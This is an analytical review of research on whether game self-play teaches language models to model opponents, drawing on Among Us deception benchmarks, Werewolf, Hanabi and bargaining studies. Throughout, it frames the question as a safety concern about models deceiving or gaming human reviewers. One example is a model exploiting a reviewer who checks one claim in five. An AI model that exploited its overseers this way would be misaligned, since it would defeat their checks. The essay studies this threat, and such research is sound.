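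Training on games helped some agents win. Qwen3-8B, which a team called In2AI trained with reinforcement learning, finished first in the unrestricted division of the track covering every game except Secret Mafia, ahead of a prompted GPT-5. Nobody asked the agents what they expected their opponents to do, so we can't tell from the result how In2AI's model won. In Colonel Blotto, which the organizers included as a test of opponent modeling, one team reported a 78.4% win rate with a network of 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Qwen3-8B. That network may well have learned to anticipate common troop allocations, but it is very unlikely to have a general understanding of other minds.

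The RLGaming team reported that its fine-tuned models overfit to specific allocations in Colonel Blotto and settled into constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The organizers conclude that many learned policies seem to exploit the opponents they met in training rather than develop robust opponent modeling. They inferred this from game logs and team reports, without measuring the agents' forecasts, but the conclusion fits the pattern in hide-and-seek.

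The Secret Mafia rankings were a poor measure of how well agents could deceive others or detect lies, because an agent could rise by following the rules while others broke them. Half of the games in the final stage contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. In the division for small models, the top-ranked agent, which its team had fine-tuned on games, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error caused a forfeit in 61 of those games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game.

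Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, directly measured players' beliefs in Among Us, a game in which one or two impostors kill crewmates while pretending to be crewmates. He tested 21 language models in 8,718 games and trained none of them on the game. When players met to discuss a killing, his benchmark, AmongUs-X, collected each player's estimate of the probability that each other player was an impostor, before and after the discussion. An impostor's deception score was the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it during the discussion.

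In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate, based on its win rate, correlated strongly with how accurately it identified impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22) and somewhat more with a measure that combines kills and survival (0.47). An impostor can win by killing quickly or staying alive until time runs out, so ratings based on wins mostly failed to measure deception. Two more elaborate rating systems had the same weakness.

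When each model played against copies of itself, every model's average deception score was negative, meaning that crewmates suspected the impostor more after the discussion than before it. Mirakhor takes this to mean that the models won without manipulating beliefs. The score can't quite establish that, because an impostor that limited the rise in suspicion would still score negative. During a meeting, crewmates pool what they have seen, which tends to expose the impostor however well it speaks, and the benchmark's software also tells listeners when a claim about a player's location is false.

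Mirakhor also describes detection as "solved", which seems too generous. The belief reports make it possible to compare the models with a crewmate who ignores all the evidence. With two impostors among six players, such a crewmate would give each of the other five a 40% chance of being an impostor and get a detection score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.749. They did better with one impostor among five players, averaging 0.871, where giving everyone a 25% chance scores about 0.81. These benchmarks use the number of players at the start, and killings before a meeting change them somewhat.

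AmongUs-X also covers only beliefs about who has which hidden role, not about what strategy another player is following. The benchmark does not score how well an impostor predicts what the crewmates will think. It therefore tests part of theory of mind, but not the part a model would need most to exploit reviewers.

Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analyzed what language-model agents said in 1,100 games of Among Us. When the agents deceived, they mostly equivocated rather than lying outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their win rates. If deception rarely wins games, rewarding wins does little to train a model to deceive better, at least until opponents become harder to beat by other means.

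A different scoring rule could change that. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a jester to a game much like Secret Mafia. With only two sides, a villager can do well by voting against whoever seems deceptive. The jester benefits from looking suspicious, so villagers must also decide whose deception to act on. *Triadic Werewolf* is a benchmark for testing models, but the same idea applies to training, where a game will teach players to reason about motives only if they can no longer win with simpler habits.

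### Whether a network knows more than it reports

One objection is that these results rely on asking models for their beliefs, and a network might represent its opponent without being able to report it. Goalkeepers sometimes dive the right way without being able to say what gave the kicker away. The fine-tuned hide-and-seek models were trained to choose moves, not to state probabilities about an opponent's beliefs.

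This objection is reasonable for the belief reports but weaker for the forecasts of the opponent's next move. For those forecasts, Xie and colleagues measured how much probability the fine-tuned model gave to each of the two possible answers, rather than asking it to write down a probability. The forecasts were still worse than the constant guess. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, because within matches the model's probabilities tended to move in the opposite direction from the true ones. However, the question's format was unlike the one the model had trained on, which may have hurt its performance.

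Mirakhor compared written beliefs with answer probabilities for the 11 models where this was possible. In games between different models, both were well calibrated, so that players given a 30% chance of being impostors were impostors about 30% of the time. The two methods also agreed on who was most suspicious. In games between copies of the same model, however, calibration errors for individual models were 0.05 to 0.11 for written beliefs and 0.22 to 0.42 for answer probabilities. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but he had up to 9,000 predictions per model, and with that many, chance alone should produce errors nearer 0.02. Answer probabilities are therefore not necessarily a better guide to a model's beliefs than what it writes.

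Payoffs are another check, because a model that forecasts well and uses its forecasts should win more, even if it can't describe them. Xie and colleagues tested direct training on probabilities in 60 matches. The size of the constant guess's error in those matches implies that a perfect forecaster would have earned about 0.23 to 0.48 points per round. The fine-tuned seeker earned about 0.05 per round against ToM2. The comparison is rough, since the 60 matches involved several opponents and a live opponent would adapt to being exploited. But if the model had detailed hidden knowledge of its opponent, it made very little use of it.

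Reports can also make a model look better than it is. To a reader who didn't know the true probabilities, the model whose forecasts, replies and moves agreed more than 99% of the time would have seemed to be reasoning carefully about its opponent.

A more direct approach is to examine the network's internal representations. Xie and colleagues cite *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) as an example of such research, but note that this kind of work leaves open how a model forecasts an opponent who adapts during play. Researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the opponent's beliefs from a model's internal activity, and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after competitive training. They would then need to alter that activity and see whether the model's moves changed accordingly, because a network can contain information it never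 uses to choose a move.

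## What game training carries over to other tasks

There is little sign so far that game training teaches language models to forecast their opponents. Yet several research groups report that it makes them better at unrelated tasks, including competition mathematics. Even if training on three-card poker raises a model's mathematics score, it may not help the model predict what a reviewer will do. That depends on what the model learned from the game.

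Near transfer is to a new opponent in the same game, as when a model that learned Kuhn Poker by playing itself faces a player who never bluffs. Middle transfer is to a new game, such as bargaining over wood and wheat after training only on poker. Far transfer is to a task that isn't a game, such as solving a geometry problem or writing the report for the reviewer with twenty minutes. These distances describe how much the task changes, not which skills transfer. For example, game training could improve the arithmetic in a model's report without helping it model the reviewer.

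### Three games and eight benchmarks

Liu and colleagues trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that each values differently. Training took 400 updates and included no mathematics problems. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that was pretrained but not later trained to follow instructions, improved from an average of 34.0% to 44.5%. A version twice the size improved from 39.5% to 49.6%, and Octothinker-8B-Base, from the Llama family, improved from 25.8% to 33.8%. Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a Qwen model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

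For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same starting models to imitate 25,000 games won by a much larger model, Qwen3-32B. This brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 39.7%, and roughly doubling the number of games didn't help. Self-play stayed about five points ahead of imitation across three runs with different random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents. When the opponent was Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% at update 16 to 62.5% at update 384, but its benchmark average ended at 33.4%, slightly below where it started. The average was 29.6% after training against a Mistral model and 43.4% after self-play on the same game. The researchers conclude that a model learns to exploit static patterns when its opponent is fixed, but has to reason when its opponent keeps improving.

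That is plausible, but self-play also differs from training against a fixed opponent in how much the model can learn from each game. A copy of the model is always about as good as the model itself, so wins and losses stay roughly balanced and each result is informative. A model that loses every game to Gemini early in training gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. Either way, the result counts against the simplest version of the transfer argument. A fixed opponent's habits are the most worth learning, yet the models that learned to beat one gained nothing on average on other tasks.

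### Tic-tac-toe against poker

To help show what carried over, Liu and colleagues also trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on each game alone. The table gives their win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which none had faced in training, and their averages on the eight benchmarks, all in percent. None of the models trained on Truth and Deception, a game about misleading another player.

| Training | Kuhn Poker | Simple Negotiation | Truth and Deception | Benchmarks |
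|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 15.6 | 49.6 | 34.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.4 | 30.5 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| Kuhn Poker | 48.5 | 28.7 | 81.6 | 43.4 |
| Simple Negotiation | 16.8 | 39.1 | 82.8 | 40.0 |
| All three games | 53.9 | 33.2 | 84.0 | 44.5 |

Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised the win rate at Truth and Deception by 30 points, compared with 32 for poker and 33 for negotiation. In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board, and a player can avoid losing by working through the possible replies, without guessing what the opponent is like. If skill at reading opponents were what transferred, poker and negotiation should have been much better preparation for a game of deception than tic-tac-toe was.

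Training also transferred poorly between poker and negotiation, the two games with hidden information. The poker-trained model did slightly worse at negotiation than the model trained only on tic-tac-toe. The negotiation-trained model did worse at poker than the model with no game training.

One comparison is consistent with a more specific kind of transfer. When the three specialists played Truth and Deception against one another, the negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its games, the tic-tac-toe specialist 48.7% and the poker specialist 45.4%. Negotiation training may have taught the winning specialist something about steering another party, or it may only have given it practice at writing offers. However, the poker specialist did worst even though it had trained on a game that involves bluffing.

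Much of the improvement in play may come from a more basic skill, following instructions. Before training, the average game lasted 1.69 moves. A legal game of tic-tac-toe needs at least five moves and a hand of Kuhn Poker at least two, so many of these games must have ended early, probably on invalid moves. A player choosing at random beat Gemini at poker 31.3% of the time, more often than the untrained model did. In Pig Dice, where a player keeps rolling for points until deciding to stop, the untrained model won 0.2% of its games and every game-trained version won at least 97.6%. Training on any of three unrelated games produced a jump of that size, which suggests that the model was learning to follow instructions.

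Results from an instruction-tuned model with no game training support this reading. It won 48.5% of its poker games against Gemini, the same share as the poker specialist, and 75.5% at Truth and Deception. It averaged 57.6% over six games, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on all three training games.

### The reasoning that reappeared in mathematics

To find out what their model had learned from games, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify the model's written reasoning from 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Three patterns appeared in both. Late in training, their model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of solutions, and looked for regularities in 35% of games and 45% of solutions.

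Liu and colleagues treat these pairs of figures as rates of transfer, but a pattern that appears in both games and mathematics may not have come from game training. Pretraining text, for example, contains many mathematics solutions divided into cases. The differences between earlier and later versions of the model are better evidence. On one problem about rounding the ages of cosmic events, an early version combined three sub-questions and got one wrong, while the final version answered them separately and got all three right.

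None of the three patterns is a prediction of what another mind will do. The closest is the search for regularities. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a model that held a jack and thought it had spotted its opponent's calling habits. The matching example from mathematics is the observation that three consecutive integers always add up to a multiple of three. If a skill did transfer from the game to mathematics, it did not include anything about opponents.

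A player uses an opponent's history to forecast its behavior, then chooses the best response to that forecast. Case analysis and expected values help only with choosing the response. They can still matter to an overseer, because a reviewer who mentions that she checks one claim in five has given the model the forecast, and it only has to calculate the expected values.

But a model can learn that kind of calculation without an opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems instead of games, it averaged 46.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly above the 44.5% from self-play. Adding self-play after the mathematics training raised the average to 47.9%, so the games contributed something further. Mathematics problems have no opponents, so we can't tell from a higher mathematics score whether the added gain had anything to do with opponents.

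### Whether any training would have done

Part of the gain may have come from reinforcement learning itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 when researchers rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, the model may have memorized the benchmark, or stronger models may benefit for some other reason. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to memorization and finds that only correct rewards help consistently on problems the model can't have seen.

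These findings concern an older model, but *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, which is closely related to the models in the self-play experiments, also improved substantially when trained with incorrect rewards. It showed weaker signs of memorization than the older model.

Liu and colleagues knew of the problem and offer two replies. The first is that performance collapsed when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model facing a random player still wins more often by playing well, so its reward isn't random. A proper control would keep the self-play games but choose the winners at random. The second reply is that training against fixed opponents produced no comparable gain. This is somewhat convincing, since it shows that reinforcement learning on poker is not enough by itself.

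Octothinker's eight-point gain is also hard to explain as a quirk of Qwen, because random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama models. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain all of the gain, but learning to keep reasoning and to finish with a usable answer could still explain much of it. When Liu and colleagues left out the separate running average for each side of a game, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

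In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating what games contribute. They had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games, checked the code automatically, and added the three games above. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself. The smaller model's average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 62.5%. It reached 60.6% when trained on the same amount of text from only the three original games, and 60.8% when trained on ordinary reasoning exercises from Qwen3-32B with no games.

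About nine-tenths of the gain was therefore available without any games. The three original games had no advantage over the ordinary exercises, while the larger collection produced a gain 1.7 points higher. Self-play after the imitation stage added another 2.4 points. Li and colleagues find that transfer grows with the number of kinds of game, which is a reason not to dismiss games as training material. However, their benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of spatial arrangements, none of which requires predicting what another agent will do.

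Competition may also improve reasoning. *Competitive Cross-Model RL with Implicit Rival Grading of Reasoning* (2026) has one model draft a solution to a mathematics problem and a second model read the draft, without its final answer, before solving the same problem. The second model earns a bonus if it succeeds where the first failed. At the same training budget, this beat a cooperative version in which the models also saw each other's work. That comparison separates the effect of competition from the effects of reinforcement learning and exchanging drafts. Spotting a rival's sign error may resemble finding a weak point in someone's argument, but it doesn't require predicting what the rival will do next.

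### Rewarding reasoning that looks general

A reward for winning treats all wins alike. One player may fold because a bet "usually indicates strength", another because she has listed the cases and compared their expected values, and both get the same credit if they win. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that self-play therefore tends to teach heuristics that are useless outside the game. Their remedy changes how much each game counts in training:

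$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + \beta\,\psi$$

Here $A_{\text{game}}$ is the result minus the running average for that side. Liu and colleagues used only this quantity. The other two are GPT-4's ratings of the reasoning. The first, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general concepts and a clear structure. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens, adapts to events and stays coherent over several turns. The weight $\beta$ is 0.2.

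Under this rule, modeling an opponent often counts as the wrong kind of reasoning. Feng and colleagues give the folding player's remark about what a bet usually means as an example of a $\varphi$ near zero, and their instructions to GPT-4 give "Opponents usually..." as an example that gets the lowest mark on general principles, though both are simple opponent models. The other rating, $\psi$, partly compensates, because a quarter of it depends on adapting to the opponent or the state of the game.

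Suppose a player wins by noticing a habit and adapting to it, with $A_{\text{game}}=1$, $\varphi=0$ and neutral marks for depth and coherence. Then $\psi$ is 0.25 and the game counts for 0.05. If GPT-4 had rated the same player's reasoning as fully abstract, the game would have counted for 1.05, or 21 times as much.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games and compared it with the untrained model and with their own rerun of plain self-play. Averaging their nine benchmark scores gives 36.9% for the untrained model, 41.9% for plain self-play and 47.2% for the modified reward. Without $\psi$, the average is 44.9%. The headline result is a doubling from 10% to 20% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, or three more problems out of 30.

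The rerun may have been a weak baseline. On the eight benchmarks that the two projects share, it averaged 37.5%, compared with 43.3% for the modified reward and the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues reported for their original. Differences in testing could explain some of the gap between the rerun and the original. So could computing time, since Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per run and Liu and colleagues used about 200 on faster chips. There was also no control run in which GPT-4 rated the games on a quality unrelated to transfer, so the gain could come from a stronger model's feedback on the reasoning rather than from the emphasis on abstraction.

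The paper's human ratings are evidence against the strong version of its argument. Five annotators rated how abstract the reasoning from the games was on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The untrained model averaged 2.48, plain self-play 3.24 and the modified reward 4.06. So rewarding wins made the reasoning more abstract, though less than rewarding abstraction directly did.

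Abstract reasoning can also be wrong. In one example that Feng and colleagues praise as a formal calculation, the model holds a jack, faces a bet, and puts the loss from folding at 0 chips and the risk from calling at 2. The correct figures are 1 and 2 if the chip already in the pot counts as a loss, or 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The model mixed the two ways of counting, though folding was still correct.

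The test of middle transfer used ten matches in each of three new games. The win rate at Truth and Deception was 80%, against 72% for the rerun, a difference of less than one match. These results do suggest that a model can get better at mathematics while training gives little credit to remarks about what opponents usually do. Nobody measured whether the model also got worse at forecasting opponents.

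### Social skill from playing every part

A model seems more likely to learn about other minds from conversation than from tic-tac-toe. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe OMAR, a method in which one model speaks for every participant in a conversation. They used SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played encounters in which each character has a private goal, such as a seller who wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer who wants to pay $1.50. GPT-5 then scored both characters on seven criteria, including whether they reached their goals and how the exchange affected their relationship, and the total was used as the reward.

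The trained model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, then held 100 conversations with the untrained original. Another version, which earlier researchers had trained on the same criteria by rewarding each remark, also talked with the original. Jiang and colleagues report that their model scored higher than both other versions, with moderate gains on the training criteria and larger gains on five new ones, including persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise.

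At least for compromise, the supervision was fairly direct, although they describe these skills as emerging without it. GPT-5 gave credit for partly reaching a goal and for keeping the relationship intact, and a compromise does both. In one of their examples, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises the other a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends tonight, so the character never has to keep the promise, but GPT-5 may still count it as considerate.

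A model from the GPT-5 family supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the results can't distinguish understanding a conversation partner from learning which conversations GPT-5 scores highly. The second possibility is closer to the reviewer's problem, but it would be skill at pleasing a judge, learned from that judge's rewards, rather than transferred opponent modeling. The design also has no arm that received only the supervised training that came before self-play, so some of the improvement may come from imitating good conversations.

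The second experiment had a more objective reward. Qwen3-4B played all sides of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles much like Secret Mafia, and earned a point for each player on the winning side, or less if that player was eliminated early. When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end had hidden their identities effectively in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Villagers that survived recognized deception 51% of the time, compared with 34% for those eliminated earlier.

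Those last figures compare surviving players with eliminated ones, not the model before and after training. The difference would exist even if training had taught no social skill, because werewolves who hide well are the ones who survive. The rise in the win rate is better evidence, but a werewolf can win more often in several ways, as the Among Us results showed.

Jiang and colleagues report that their training easily went wrong. One team wins every game of Werewolf however badly everyone speaks, so a winning player could earn credit for repeating the rules or drifting between languages. Training failed without the measures they used to prevent this, which were starting with games by human experts, having GPT-5 withhold credit from poor remarks, and stopping training when the problems became severe.

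OMAR discusses general social intelligence but tests transfer only to tasks close to the training tasks. The trained model either met a new partner in SOTOPIA encounters not used in training, or played Werewolf after training on Werewolf. The five new criteria changed only how the same kind of conversation was scored. These tests don't show that training on Werewolf helps in SOTOPIA, or that training on either helps with a task outside role-play.

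### Measuring the forecast itself

To show near transfer of opponent modeling, researchers would need to pair the trained model with a new opponent whose action probabilities they know, and score the model's forecasts after each round. The forecasts should be more accurate than a constant guess, and the model's moves should change when the opponent changes. Xie and colleagues made such measurements in hide-and-seek, but only within that game.

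Testing for middle transfer requires scoring forecasts in a game whose rules and vocabulary differ from those of the training game. For example, a model trained on Kuhn Poker and a copy trained on tic-tac-toe could both play hide-and-seek. If the poker-trained model forecasts better, and the two are equally good at following the rules and choosing a best response to a given forecast, then some skill at reading opponents has probably carried over.

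A far-transfer test could use short stories about office work. In one question, a colleague has read the first draft of a budget but not the correction, and the model must predict which figure she will quote. A matched question uses the same documents and arithmetic but asks which figure is correct. If opponent modeling transfers, competitive training should improve answers to the first kind of question more than answers to the second. A model that has only become better at reading and calculating should improve on both.

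Liu, Feng, Jiang and their colleagues do not report a measurement of this kind, and neither does *GameSmith*. The papers report wins, benchmark scores, ratings of written reasoning, and a judge's opinion of conversations. Liu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could train the tic-tac-toe and poker specialists again and ask both to predict an opponent's moves in a game that neither has played.

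## From copies of itself to human partners and opponents

A model trained by self-play has played only with copies of itself, so what it learned about the other player may not be true of people. How much that matters depends on what the game rewards.

### Two ways to pass in a corridor

Two players walk toward each other in a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and score a point each. Otherwise, they collide and score nothing.

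| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

An agent that trains with copies of itself drifts toward whichever side it happens to favor early on, because that side is then the better choice for the copy too. Suppose it then meets people, 90% of whom keep right. The agent averages 0.9 if training settled on right and 0.1 if it settled on left. If both outcomes are equally likely, its expected score is 0.5, the same as for an agent that flips a coin. The training score can't be used to distinguish the two outcomes, because it is a perfect 1 in both.

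In richer games, players have more conventions to agree on. Ten independent conventions like this one can combine in 1,024 ways. All of these work equally well between copies of the same agent, but people may use only a few.

If the scoring is changed so that the agent wins a point from the other player when they keep to the same side and loses one when they don't, the game becomes matching pennies, and choosing at random averages 0 against anybody. An agent that knew people's habits would always keep right and average 0.8. A competitive agent that doesn't know those habits can still choose at random and miss only that gain, whereas a cooperative agent that doesn't know them can do very badly.

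Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the same asymmetry with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets 1 if the human makes a mistake. They suggest this asymmetry is why agents trained only against other agents can still beat human experts at games such as Go.

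So beating people at a zero-sum game is weak evidence that an agent can predict them. Winning an undeserved score from a reviewer looks more like the cooperative case in one respect, because a misleading claim works only if the reviewer reads it the way the model expects.

### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five colored stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend a token on a hint that points out all of the partner's cards of one color or one number. Hints are scarce, so players give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

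In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying the random seed and network size. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

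Hu and colleagues changed what training rewards. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected score when the players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play maximizes this directly, while their method, other-play, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the colors separately for each player. A private rule such as "red means play your newest card" stops working when one player's red is the other's blue.

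The effect shows in a simpler game where two strangers must pick the same lever out of ten. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two trained separately match about one time in nine. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth, the only lever that differs from the rest, and score 0.9 every time.

Other-play raised the average score between separately trained Hanabi agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Hu and colleagues also tried agents that reason several levels deep about their partner, but none coordinated well with partners they hadn't trained with. Deeper reasoning doesn't help much if an agent starts with the wrong guess about what its partner means by a red hint.

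Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. Teams with the self-play bot lost 85% of their games by making three wrong plays, compared with 45% for teams with the other-play bot. Yet the self-play bot averaged 20.99 points with separately trained versions of itself that differed only in their random seed, so these versions shared conventions that people couldn't follow.

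The other-play bot was also trained without human data, so it probably did better because it had fewer private conventions, not because it modeled people better. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) cites an average score of 17 for pairs of people playing online. That figure may be unreliable because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes, online players often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach.

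### What the human partners said

A team can score well even when the partners don't understand each other. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 adults played three games with the other-play bot and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, without knowing which bot they were playing with. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions that compared the bots directly, including which one they trusted more and which one understood them better. Answers to the eighth question, about mental workload, were split.

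When the other-play bot failed to act on several hints, a participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another remark was "At this point, I don't know what the point is". Experienced players rated the bot lower than novices did. One of them scored a total of 70 points with the bot and 35 with SmartBot, but still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the survey allowed.

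Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to the people adapting. This complicates any test with human players, because the score improves if a person learns to work around an agent's odd habits, even if the agent has learned nothing about people. A later study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the AI's actions were.

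### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent does better with people if it trains with a model that imitates them. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup for 20 points. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded roughly 16 games played by pairs of people and trained a simple network to predict what a person would do next. They then used reinforcement learning to train one agent to cook alongside this network. The comparison agents trained through self-play or within a small population of agents.

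Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. Overall, the agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than both alternatives. It did best in three layouts and about as well as the better alternative in the other two.

The evidence is somewhat fragile. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many of them because the participants were getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The advantage was also smaller than in tests with a simulated person, probably because real people learned to adapt to the self-play agents.

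The failures fit the corridor example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent waited for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues also found that the agents' own policies predicted people's actions poorly, while the imitation network predicted them reasonably well.

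But an agent may not need human data to work well with people. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a varied group of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. With human partners in the same kind of cooking game, it scored higher than both agents trained by self-play and agents trained with a model that imitates people, and people also preferred it.

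This is the best support here for the premise that a skill learned without people can transfer to people. But the skill came from training with varied partners, which ordinary self-play doesn't provide. Like the sumo wrestler, the agent may have learned to cope with many kinds of partner without identifying any of them. It also learned to help its partner, and exploiting someone might require more specific knowledge.

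Simulated people are not a safe substitute for real ones in such tests. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared human games of *Overcooked* with games played by imitation models and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behavior. An agent could play well with simulated partners and still coordinate poorly with a person who, for example, delivers every soup herself.

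### Language models that bargain with people

Those agents learned their games from scratch. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) instead started from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and had it play Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to them but not to the other. They exchange messages, then privately submit what they want to keep, and both score zero if their claims don't add up to the items available.

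Liao and colleagues could vary the amount of competition without changing the rest of the game. If the players' items are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, the first player's reward is

$$R_1=X+\lambda Y$$

With $\lambda=1$ the game is cooperative, with $\lambda=0$ each player's payoff depends only on their own items, and with $\lambda=-1$ the game is zero-sum. In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They ran up to ten rounds for each payoff rule. They also recruited people online, who played 1,175 games with the models. The table gives average scores and agreement rates before and after training.

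| Payoff | Score with a copy | Score with people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Own items only | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Zero-sum | Always 0 on average | Not reported | About 5% after training |

Cooperative scores count both players' items and can reach 19, while the maximum in the other two versions is 10. The 11.6 is a peak score, and scores with people had begun to fall before the tenth round. The zero-sum result comes from preliminary tests.

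The middle row is weaker evidence for transfer than it first appears. The model trained only against itself, in a game where the two players' interests partly clash, and its score with people rose sixfold. But Liao and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to reaching agreement more often. The untrained model submitted invalid claims, invented items and lost track of what it had agreed to, while the trained model mostly followed the rules.

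The quality of the deals supports their explanation. When players care only about their own items, a deal is efficient if neither could do better without the other doing worse. The proportion of deals that were efficient (the share of games that ended efficiently divided by the share that ended in agreement) rose from about 32% to 48% with copies. With people, it was 67% before training and 64% after. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores. Among games that ended in agreement, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.34 with copies and −0.04 with people. The model seems to have learned something about bargaining with copies of itself that didn't help it bargain with people.

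The model also didn't learn to lie more. GPT-4 checked games between copies of the model and flagged 27% of messages before training and 6% afterwards for misstating the model's own values, making impossible proposals or contradicting an agreement. That measure mixes lies with mistakes, so it can't rule out that the model got better at a few useful lies. But it suggests honest bargaining was good enough to win reward.

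In the zero-sum version, the model developed a private convention much like those in Hanabi. It learned to submit the items the other player should receive, although each player is supposed to claim items for themselves. Two copies that do this reach a valid agreement, but a person who follows the rules will submit the same list as the model, and the two claims will conflict.

The model could no longer bargain with people, but it wasn't losing to them, because either player can force a score of zero by refusing to agree. This result is therefore consistent with the idea that zero-sum play holds up against anyone. The training method also favored the convention, because winning games were so rare that Liao and colleagues kept zero-scoring games that ended in agreement.

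### Newer agents and the missing forecast

Models have become much better at bargaining since GPT-3.5. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that was rewarded in training for the economic value of its deals. The model reportedly earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and still did well against stronger counterparts and hostile personas that were absent from its training. This is better evidence of bargaining skill than anything in Deal or No Deal, but the paper's main comparisons are with other language models, which may behave more like the trained model than people do.

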